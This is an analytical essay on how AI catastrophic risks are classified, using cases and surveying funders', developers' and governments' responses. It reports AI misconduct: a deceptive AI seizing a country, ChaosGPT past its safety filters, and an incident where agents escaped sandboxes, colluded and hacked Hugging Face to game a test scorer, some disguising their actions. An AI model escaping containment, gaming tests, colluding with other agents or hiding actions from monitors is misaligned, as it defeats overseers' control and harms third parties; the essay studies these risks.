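Suppose the head of an AI company orders an AI that he thinks is loyal to help him seize his country. The AI has had other goals all along, and after carrying out the plan it keeps power for itself. The case is a human power grab followed by a sudden AI takeover, though the AI might have been deceiving him for years.

Removing only the AI's disloyalty or only the executive's ambition might replace one catastrophe with another. If the AI had really been loyal, the country would have had a human dictator. If the executive had been content with his job, a deceptive AI would still have been running inside his company.

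People who call this power concentration will try to limit what the executive can do, and people who call it misalignment will test the AI for hidden goals. An independent audit helps with both, because a secret loyalty and a goal picked up in training are both hidden dispositions. A rule that AI must refuse to help with coups is less useful, since an AI that deceives its owner may also ignore the rule.

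### A false alarm between two states

The second case is Critch's flash war, in which two nuclear powers automate retaliation and one system's malfunction starts a war. Both governments only wanted to deter each other. Nobody gains lasting power, and the war takes minutes, although the governments may have spent years handing control to these systems.

On 26 September 1983, one person stopped something similar. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how a Soviet warning system reported American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Automatic retaliation leaves no one to make that judgement. A government could put a person back in that role without waiting for its rival to do the same, which would stop its own false alarms from starting a war but not its rival's. Its leaders might still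 refuse, because they could prefer a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their weapons to a 99 per cent chance of losing a war.

A nuclear war involving AI can be an accident, a structural risk, and an example of AI as an existential risk factor all at once. Seeing it as an accident suggests better sensors as a remedy, while seeing it as a structural risk suggests an agreement to keep people in charge of retaliation. If AI is an existential risk factor here, analysts should include the danger it adds in their estimate of the risk from nuclear war.

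### A terrorist's agent

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a crude precedent for the third case. A month after GPT-4's release, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent called ChaosGPT, with instructions to "destroy humanity". ChaosGPT collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but it couldn't plan well enough to do more. In a more serious hypothetical version, a terrorist releases a much more capable agent to attack a power grid, and the agent then starts copying itself and gathering money for aims of its own.

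Suppose a terrorist releases an AI agent to attack a power grid, and the agent then spreads in ways he did not intend. Stopping him would have prevented this release, though perhaps not a release by someone else. An agent that obeyed him would still have attacked the grid. If the agent keeps spreading, any lasting power goes to the AI. The harm starts suddenly and may continue for a long time.

Before a terrorist releases an AI agent, the misuse label is a good guide because it leads developers to check their customers and train models to refuse. After the release, the label could mislead, because the agent could keep operating even if the police arrested the terrorist. Defenders would then have to find its copies and cut off its computing power, as they would with any AI that had escaped human control. Most of the same precautions would apply to people who might release such an agent without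 wanting harm, for example because they believe AI deserves freedom.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including a research model it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents, without any human telling them to, escaped their isolated environments and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

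METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test, and many had tasks that could not be done as intended. They had found a way to work out the answers, but wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check their methods too. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI put more weight on a search for solutions, but both accounts describe cheating. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

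Changing one agent would probably have made little difference. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, but it went on without them. Another hesitated, then continued when a fellow agent announced that it had permission. Different procedures at OpenAI might have been enough to prevent the breach. The company had not used all its normal safeguards in the test. It later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. It also wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs, some of which one team had noticed in late May.

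The agents' access was temporary, and OpenAI began stopping the runs after an alert on 19 July. The attack took days, but the behaviour behind it had been developing for about two months.

These findings have limits. OpenAI was explaining its own failure, and the outside investigators did not check its account. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, did not have a small part of the agents' communications, and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report, although METR wrote that the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted.

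Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her own view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Compared with cheating by AI six months earlier, she felt the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far the behaviour had moved, on no agreed scale, and is not a probability of takeover. She feared that agents might next set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring. The July agents weren't attempting this, but about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained small, successful attempts by agents to disguise their actions, which makes the next step easier to imagine.

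If the problem was misalignment, the remedy is better training, and OpenAI is teaching its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. Better supervision is the remedy if the problem was organisational failure, and OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Calling the problem misuse would have directed attention to customers, who had nothing to do with it.

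### The kinds of risk compared

| Kind of risk | Who intends what? | Would changing one agent prevent it? | Who ends up with power? | Sudden or slow? | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone AI takeover (the original scenario) | An AI has goals nobody intended | Yes, if that AI were aligned | An AI | Usually sudden | Executive; terrorist; Hugging Face, on a small scale |
| Misuse | A person intends harm | Often, unless others would try | Usually nobody new | Usually sudden | Executive; terrorist |
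| Structural risk | Nobody need intend harm | Usually not | Anyone or nobody | Either | False alarm |
| AI as a risk factor | Anything | Depends on the factor | Depends on the catastrophe | Often builds slowly | False alarm |
| Multipolar failure | Each actor pursues its own aims | Usually not | AI systems together, or nobody | Minutes or years | False alarm |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody need intend it | Usually not | AI-run institutions | Slow | None |
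| Power concentration | A few people want to rule | Often, unless others would try | A few people | Either | Executive, at first |
| S-risk | Anything | Depends on the cause | Anyone or nobody | Either, but can last very long | None necessarily |

A case can fit several categories because the categories describe different things. Misuse is about intentions, power concentration is about who gains, gradual disempowerment is about speed as well as who loses, and an s-risk is about the amount of suffering. A cruel dictator's coup could therefore be misuse, power concentration and an s-risk at once.

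Whether a case is sudden or slow is a poor guide to how much time there is to prevent it. Each sudden case could have followed a long preparation, during which someone could have stepped in.

### Other ways to divide the risks

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks by cause into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The organisational category covers part of the Hugging Face incident that the seven newer kinds of risk tend to miss. But the categories overlap. The paper's malicious-use story, in which extremists make a virus, depends on a company's model leaking first. In its story about races, a false alarm starts an automated war.

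The schemes also classify the same risk differently. Hendrycks and colleagues put power concentration under malicious use, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts it among the systemic risks that accumulate. An audit aimed at malicious individuals might miss a company that became dominant just by growing.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms to whole societies by who is accountable. They ask these questions in order:

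1. Is one group primarily accountable for creating the AI? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did its creators expect a major impact? If not, the harm was bigger than expected.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? If not, it was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it was wilful indifference.
5. Did they act for a state? This separates state weaponisation from criminal weaponisation.

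Critch and Russell's scheme has a place for every harm, but they warn that this alone doesn't make a scheme useful. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every harm. Their scheme is useful for deciding whom to regulate, but less useful for the case of the deceived executive. None of its questions is about the AI's own aims, so his plot counts as criminal weaponisation whether or not the AI is loyal.

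The MIT AI Risk Repository collects other people's lists of AI risks. *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2025) announced a fourth version more than twice the size of the one released sixteen months earlier. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, since updated) counts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. It classifies each by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment) and by seven areas of harm, with 24 subdivisions. About 21 per cent of the coded risks didn't fit neatly under either humans or AI as the cause, often because the source was unclear or the two interacted. A risk can also belong to more than one area of harm.

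The table applies the three schemes to the four cases.

| Case | Hendrycks and colleagues | Critch and Russell | MIT AI Risk Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived executive | Malicious use; rogue AI | Criminal weaponisation | Power centralisation; AI pursuing its own goals |
| False alarm | AI race | Diffusion of responsibility, or state weaponisation | Lack of robustness; competitive dynamics; multi-agent risks |
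| Terrorist's agent | Malicious use; rogue AI | Criminal weaponisation, if the terrorist counts as the creator | Weapons and mass harm; AI pursuing its own goals |
| Hugging Face | Organisational risk; rogue AI | Bigger than expected, though the harm was not society-wide | AI pursuing its own goals; multi-agent risks; security |

The Hugging Face incident also shows gaps in existing lists of AI risks. It mainly involved a model that OpenAI hadn't deployed, but only 13 per cent of the risks that Slattery and colleagues catalogued arise before deployment. Only 7 per cent of the frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk by seven attributes instead of one label, much like the comparison of kinds above. But it treats sudden loss of control as the work of a single agent,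 which would exclude a takeover attempt by 700 agents.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) criticises the repository for mapping risks without showing how to measure any particular one. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. They also haven't tested whether independent users would classify a new risk in the same way.

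### Counting a catastrophe once

Overlapping labels distort a total probability, though they do no harm in a catalogue. In an invented example, three specialists each estimate the chance of catastrophe from their own kind of risk.

| How the catastrophe happens | Probability | Specialists who count it |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses an obedient AI | 2% | Misuse |
| A terrorist's agent pursues its own aims | 2% | Misuse and misalignment |
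| A misaligned AI takes over without a race | 1% | Misalignment |
| A race leads a company to release a misaligned AI | 3% | Misalignment and structural risk |
| A false alarm starts an automated war | 2% | Structural risk |

The specialists would report 4, 6 and 5 per cent, which add up to 15, but the real total is 10. Treating the three risks as independent gives 1 − (0.96 × 0.94 × 0.95), or 14.3 per cent, which is still too high because the formula allows only for the small overlap that would occur by chance.

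*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that there are several independent catastrophic risks, and that aligning advanced AI would leave some of them in place. The second claim holds in the example. The probabilities are not statistically independent, though, because the same event can belong to two categories. The paper also notes that people might prevent misuse for years and then fail when the technology or its users change, so estimates can be compared only if they cover the same period.

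The benefits of prevention also overlap. Preventing every catastrophe that involves misalignment would remove 6 points, and preventing every one that involves structural risk would remove 5, but preventing both kinds would remove 8 rather than 11. If alignment means only that AI obeys its user, alignment would remove at most 4 points, because the terrorist's agent would still carry out his attack.

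### Which distinctions guide action

It is more useful to ask whether an AI that did what its user wanted would have prevented the harm. In the Hugging Face incident it probably would have, because OpenAI wanted its agents to stay inside the test. An obedient AI would still have helped the executive and the terrorist, and a malfunctioning sensor can start a war even if no AI has the wrong goals. These three cases were chosen because they are hard to classify, so they can't show what share of real catastrophes alignment would prevent.

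The cases also differ in who has to act. OpenAI could improve its own tests, but a company can't rely on its head to police himself, so the executive's case needs outside auditors. One developer's refusals won't stop a terrorist who can use another model, and neither government can remove the danger of a false alarm without the other.

Prevention also depends on whether people can still reverse the harm, but none of the three published schemes sorts risks this way. OpenAI could shut down its agents and repair its systems, but the executive might find out that his AI was disloyal only when he tried to switch it off.

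## What funders, developers and governments did with the longer list

Funders, AI companies and governments have to divide up the risks too, because each grant, safety test or law has to cover something specific. Since about 2023 they have spent money, assigned staff and set formal limits to prevent AI-assisted weapons and hacking and to keep AI systems under control. Structural risk, gradual disempowerment, power concentration and s-risks appear on some of their lists, but few people work on them, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set no thresholds for them.

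### Career advice and grants

80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by how much good one more person could do by working on them. In 2016 it scored ten problems, and AI came first. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours' assumptions made AI over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, which came last. AI was a single entry, and its supporting article was mainly about AI with goals that conflict with human interests.

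80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (June 2025) announced an article on AI-enabled power grabs, which it ranked near the top. The article covered similar ground to an older entry on stable totalitarianism. Gradual disempowerment, s-risks and the moral status of digital minds went on a list of more speculative "emerging" problems. 80,000 Hours thought so few people worked on power grabs that joining them might do more good than working on AI takeover. It also thought power grabs might turn out to be a small problem if people dealt properly with the others on the list.

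Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced the career-advice ranking as it stood in January 2026, with power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. In under a decade, extreme power concentration, one of the newer risks, had come to rank just below power-seeking AI, the original one.

Open Philanthropy, for which Karnofsky assessed AI risk in 2016, became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has supported AI safety since 2015. It has helped its main donors give away over $4 billion across all its causes, which also include malaria vaccines and farm animals.

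Coefficient Giving's AI fund supports technical safety research, governance and policy, and capacity building, according to My Research Connect's grants listing *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. These categories describe types of work. A policy grant might concern terrorism, an arms race or a coup, so even a full breakdown by category would not show how much money goes toward each risk.

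In 2016, Karnofsky gave unemployment and inequality lower priority than accidents and misuse. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving was inviting proposals on how AI will affect the global poor. Technion's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026), a notice to researchers at the Israeli university, gives the example of a programme to help emerging economies cope with disruption to jobs. The funding was for work on global health, so applicants did not have to argue that lost jobs could lead to an existential catastrophe.

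New topics can also start with small grants. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* usually gives between $10,000 and $150,000 to early-stage projects, mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A grant of that size could pay a researcher to write about gradual disempowerment for a year, but it would be too small to fund an institute.

### Counting the people

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety work and 49 that do other AI safety work, such as policy and advocacy. McAleese used each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research to guess how many people worked on safety there full time.

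| | 2022 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical work | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

Much of the apparent fivefold growth in non-technical work over three years, or about 71 per cent a year, probably comes from a longer list of organisations, because McAleese found growth of only about 30 per cent a year within the 2025 data. He also cites the rise in researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025.

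The true numbers may be higher. One commenter noticed that each new count had raised the estimates for past years and suggested that McAleese was still missing a third to a half of the technical researchers. That would put the 2025 figure between 900 and 1,200. Another was surprised by how few people he had counted at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese agreed that he might be underestimating the number of safety researchers at the companies, where many people work on safety only some of the time.

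He sorted the technical organisations by method, such as interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), so his count does not show how many people study each risk. The only such estimate comes from 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, an undated guide that uses 2025 data. It estimates that about 1,000 people research alignment and control, while tens of people work directly on AI-enabled power concentration.

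The comparison is rough. The figure of 1,000 is based on McAleese's total, which includes 500 people who do non-technical work, some of whom may well study power concentration. 80,000 Hours does not explain how it arrived at "tens". But the gap would be large even if alignment had 600 researchers and power concentration had 90, and MacAskill estimated an even larger one.

The 80,000 Hours guide estimates that about $1 billion a year goes to alignment and control, compared with $10 billion for preventing catastrophic pandemics. Both figures count only government and grant funding, and both are deliberately high estimates, accurate only to the nearest power of ten. The first works out to $1 million for each of the 1,000 researchers the guide counts, which suggests that the true figure is lower. The guide gives no figure for power concentration.

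### What developers test for

The leading AI companies each have a policy that lists dangerous abilities, describes how the company tests for them, and commits it to safeguards if a model has them. The trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked hacking, weapons (chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological), persuasion, and "model autonomy", which covered AI that could act and copy itself without human help.

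OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, the framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before releasing it.

OpenAI moved five other abilities into a category for further research. Four concern an AI escaping human control: acting for a long time without direction, copying itself and resisting shutdown, deliberately doing badly on tests, and undermining its safeguards. The fifth concerns nuclear and radiological weapons.

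OpenAI also published the criteria that an ability must meet before the company tracks it:

1. There is a plausible way for it to lead to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure it.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning that it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Nobody could do the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
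5. People would feel the harm immediately or could not repair it.

These criteria exclude several of the newer risks. A coup that permanently ended a democracy might kill nobody and cause no financial loss, so it could fail the severity criterion. Gradual disempowerment might be severe and irreversible, but no test of a single model could measure how close a society was to it. The suffering of digital minds would not count either, unless OpenAI regarded them as people.

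OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework altogether. In the trial version, the highest level of persuasion risk described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI had tests for persuasion, and recent models had already reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) proposed to deal with persuasion through OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

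Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the original framework, because other companies' policies lacked it, and he pointed out that it was now not even a research topic.

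Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model would reach if people could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended its framework to models that might stop their operators from directing, changing or shutting them down. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

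Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research. A month earlier, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a longer list of five classes of risk in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology": AI that acts against its makers, people who use AI for destruction, people who use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast progress. He counted AI companies among those who might seize power.

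Anthropic's thresholds deal mostly with the first two of Amodei's classes. The company addresses power grabs through Claude's constitution, which sets rules for the model's behaviour but, unlike a threshold, cannot hold up a release. Anthropic has no threshold for disruption to jobs or the wider effects of progress.

Spending changed fastest after something went wrong. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was rewriting its framework again. Its new monitoring took about 20 per cent more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By November, the company trained its most advanced models with no live internet access and required a safety review before each new stage of a model's use (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It also tested its barriers by asking its strongest models to try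 to escape.

Staffing is harder to follow from outside. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What governments wrote down

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They worried mainly about misuse and loss of control, especially in hacking and biotechnology. They added that AI might amplify dangers such as disinformation, which is close to Ord's idea of a risk factor. The declaration did not mention coups or a gradual loss of human influence.

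Many of the same governments backed the *International AI Safety Report*, which informs governments but does not bind them. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The 2026 edition classes loss of control as a malfunction and covers jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks, including the worry that people will rely on AI so much that they lose the ability to think for themselves. That overlaps with gradual disempowerment, although the report deals more with individuals than with states. The 2025 edition had covered six systemic risks, including market concentration, the environment and privacy, so the systemic list got shorter even as the report took up a question closer to human control.

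Binding rules cover a narrower set of risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must look for other risks as well as always assessing these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also from 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

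To satisfy both laws, OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which put manipulation back on the company's list of risks. The framework covers all four of the EU's risks and has three tiers of danger for hacking and for weapons. It has no tiers for manipulation, because OpenAI thinks that monitoring models after release works better than testing them beforehand. It has tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls them exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

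OpenAI defines the risks in this document as those of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. A single incident is easy to investigate, and this criterion suits harms such as a bomb or a blackout. But gradual disempowerment may never produce such an incident, and a power grab might produce one only at the end, after the decisions that made it possible.

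In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrower remit left out harms that existing systems were already causing, but the institute went on studying whether models might escape human control, treating the older concern about misaligned AI as a security risk.

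### Whether ease of measurement explains the pattern

| Kind of risk | Developers' thresholds | Official lists | People and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Yes, with tests before release | EU code, Bletchley, 2026 report | Staff at companies and government institutes |
| Loss of control | Some, many still exploratory | EU code, Bletchley, 2026 report | About 600 technical researchers in 2025, some of them on other risks |
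| Manipulation | Google DeepMind; OpenAI dropped its own in 2025 | EU code, 2026 report | No separate count |
| Structural risk | None | Partly, as systemic risk | Some of the 500 non-technical staff in 2025 |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | Touched on as human autonomy | "Emerging" for 80,000 Hours since 2025 |
| Power concentration | None | Hardly | Tens of people |
| S-risk | None | No | Two organisations on 80,000 Hours' list |

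Ease of measurement partly explains which risks are tracked. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can be measured, so it leaves out nuclear weapons although they are obviously dangerous. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. The difficulty with power concentration is more basic, because researchers have not agreed on what to measure. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar reported that some people fear a deliberate seizure of power and others fear economic forces that enrich a few. Even those who fear a deliberate seizure disagree about whether to worry more about the head of an AI company or a head of state.

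But several facts don't fit this explanation. OpenAI had a working scale for persuasion and dropped it. It tracks AI that improves AI, although the "High" level, a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, isn't easy to measure. A fall in labour's share of national income is one of the main signs of gradual disempowerment, and statisticians have calculated that share for decades, yet none of these companies or laws sets a level that would trigger action. Funders also support work whose results they can't measure. Coefficient Giving funds biosecurity, although it gives the chance of a catastrophe from bioterrorism as its example of a goal too hard to measure for formal cost-effectiveness analysis to help much.

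A better explanation is that the risks with thresholds are those a developer can address when deciding whether to release a particular model. The company can test that model for skill in biology or hacking, add safeguards, and hold it back if the safeguards fail. No such decision would stop an arms race, which is partly why Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of Google DeepMind's plan. Gradual disempowerment involves thousands of companies over many years. In the case of power concentration, the danger may come from the person who decides whether to release the model.

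Part of the gap might also be because some of these ideas are new. Forethought's report on coups and Kulveit and colleagues' paper both appeared only in 2025. But that can't be the whole reason, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe described structural risk in 2019 and Tomasik was writing about astronomical suffering in 2011. OpenAI, by contrast, was tracking AI that improves AI within a few years of starting to write such policies.

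## Whether the longer list diluted or improved priorities

Companies and governments have added many of the newer risks to their documents but spent little on them. The low spending would be sensible if the additions distracted people from AI takeover, but a serious mistake if the original list was too short.

### The case for dilution

In 2006 Yudkowsky wanted one careful team to build a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one, but he now wants nobody to build superhuman AI. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes their thesis that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere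 on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

If nobody could control a superintelligence and it would kill everyone, most of the other risks on the longer list would matter only where they affect whether somebody builds one. A dictator couldn't use it to rule forever, because it would kill him too, and a terrorist couldn't aim it. Two governments racing to build it would be competing for something neither could use. Their race would still matter, though, because it would make a ban harder to agree on.

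People who are less sure of doom can also worry about dilution, because ministers and researchers have limited time. A minister may have an hour a week for AI. If the briefing covers biased software, lost jobs, fake videos, coups and extinction, the minister can act on the first three and feel that the job is done. The companies may be doing something similar when they set firmer thresholds for hacking than for loss of control.

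The term "AI safety" has also become vaguer. It can now mean preventing a chatbot from giving bad medical advice or preventing the end of humanity, so two people can both support it and want quite different things. The British government dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute when it narrowed the institute's remit.

A review of the book in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The last question is the most relevant to the longer list, because a plague, a coup or a war could come from AI that is well short of superintelligence and does what its users tell it to do. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, neglecting the years before it could be a mistake.

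### The case for improvement

People who favour the longer list point out that some of the newer risks have very few people working on them. New researchers can still answer the obvious questions there, such as what a secret loyalty is and who could build one into an AI, whereas in a crowded field they would have to find something that everyone else had missed.

Supporters of the longer list also want a plan that still works if the main scenario is wrong. Yudkowsky's argument for planning around a sudden jump holds for technical alignment work, which would also help in a slow takeoff, but it holds less well for a whole field's effort. If the whole field plans for a sudden jump and AI instead improves gradually in many hands, nobody will have prepared for the problems that alignment doesn't solve.

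The longer list may also bring allies. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise concern about AI.

Concern expressed in a survey is far from political action, and allies may want measures that don't address takeover. A parent worried about chatbots and teenagers might support age limits but have no interest in a treaty on superintelligence. Hutchinson's worry about an incentive to emphasise whatever unites people applies here too. Allies help prevent takeover only if they support measures that would also make it less likely, so the argument depends on how many such measures exist.

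### How the answer depends on the risk of takeover

Much of this dispute comes down to one probability. Let T be the probability of an AI takeover and R the probability of a permanent human dictatorship. If the two are independent, and a good future requires avoiding both, its probability is

(1 − T) × (1 − R)

Cutting R by a small amount d raises this by (1 − T) × d. The numbers from here to the end of the next subsection are illustrative. The gain is 0.05d for someone who puts the chance of takeover at 95 per cent, and 0.9d, or 18 times as much, for someone who puts it at 10 per cent. The pessimist expects an AI to be in charge in 95 worlds out of 100, where it will hardly matter that nobody became a dictator first.

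Cutting takeover risk by d is worth (1 − R) × d, where R is the other risk, or 0.97d if R is 3 per cent. The optimist should therefore value a one-point cut in either risk about equally, while the pessimist should value a one-point cut in takeover risk about 19 times as much as the same cut in the other. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Soares describes experts as divided between those who see a 2–20 per cent chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who see a chance above 90 per cent. If so, we should expect them to disagree about the rest of the list even when neither side is reasoning badly.

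The formula also gives the pessimist a reason not to abandon work on the other risks permanently. If a treaty cut takeover risk from 95 to 50 per cent, reducing the risk of dictatorship by one percentage point would be worth ten times as much as before. Somebody would then need to know how to prevent a dictatorship, and earlier work on the problem would help.

Two of the formula's assumptions can mislead. The first is that a dictatorship would be a total loss. As the comparison of human and AI takeover showed, many people expect a dictatorship to destroy only part of the future's value. If it destroyed half, cutting R would be worth half as much. The second is that the risks are independent. A race between companies is dangerous in itself and also makes takeover more likely, so slowing the race lowers T directly. Even someone who thinks takeover is 95 per cent likely therefore has a strong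 reason to work on structural risks such as this.

### Where one more person would help most

A funder wants to know how much one more person could reduce each risk. Suppose that takeover has a 10 per cent probability and 1,000 people working on it, and dictatorship has a 3 per cent probability and 30 people. Suppose also that adding 1 per cent to the number of people working on a risk removes 0.1 per cent of that risk.

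Adding one person to work on takeover increases that workforce by 0.1 per cent, which removes 0.01 per cent of a 10 per cent risk, or 1 chance in 100,000. Adding one person to work on dictatorship increases that workforce by 3.3 per cent, which removes 0.33 per cent of a 3 per cent risk, or 10 chances in 100,000. Multiplying each result by the chance of avoiding the other catastrophe gives the first row of the table. The other rows change one assumption at a time. All values are added chances per 100,000 of avoiding both catastrophes.

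| Case | One more person on takeover | One more person on dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.97 | 9.0 |
| Takeover risk is 95% | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| Dictatorship is 20 times harder to prevent | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Dictatorship can only come later, when 1,000 people will be working on it | 0.97 | 0.27 |

With the starting figures, an extra person would do about nine times as much good working on the neglected risk as on takeover. The two options are equal when takeover risk is about 51 per cent, and above that the extra person should work on takeover. One of the two groups Soares describes puts the risk well above that level, and the other puts it well below.

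The third row matters because neglect can be a sign that a risk is hard to reduce. Few people may work on preventing dictatorship because nobody knows how to do it, and a would-be dictator may control the organisations that are supposed to stop him. The factor of 20 is a guess. Nobody has measured the true figure for any risk on the list, and that figure could easily change the answer.

The order of the two catastrophes doesn't change the multiplied chance of avoiding both, but it does affect who will be available to help. If dictatorship becomes possible only after a safe superintelligence is built, people can work on preventing it then, with far more staff and better tools, so one person's effort today adds little. Work today matters more if a coup needs only the AI of the next few years. Forethought's scenarios mostly need AI that surpasses human experts, so a coup and an AI takeover may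 become possible within a short time of each other.

The idea that returns diminish is also a guess. The thousandth alignment researcher may achieve more than the thirtieth because the tools and teachers exist by then.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a probability needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or an exact model, as poker players have. Estimates of AI risk have neither, so they are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. How much weight people give to extinction also depends on their ethics.

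Narayanan and Kapoor also think the takeover scenario is mistaken about how technology spreads. They compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, and they expect organisations to let an AI make important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, they argue, the owner would stop using it long before letting it run a factory.

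Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk and think the danger comes from what people and organisations do with AI. They list inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. They acknowledge that these harms resemble those in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but think they are unlikely to be existential. Their list is nearly as long as the one in the earlier sections, with takeover ranked near the bottom.

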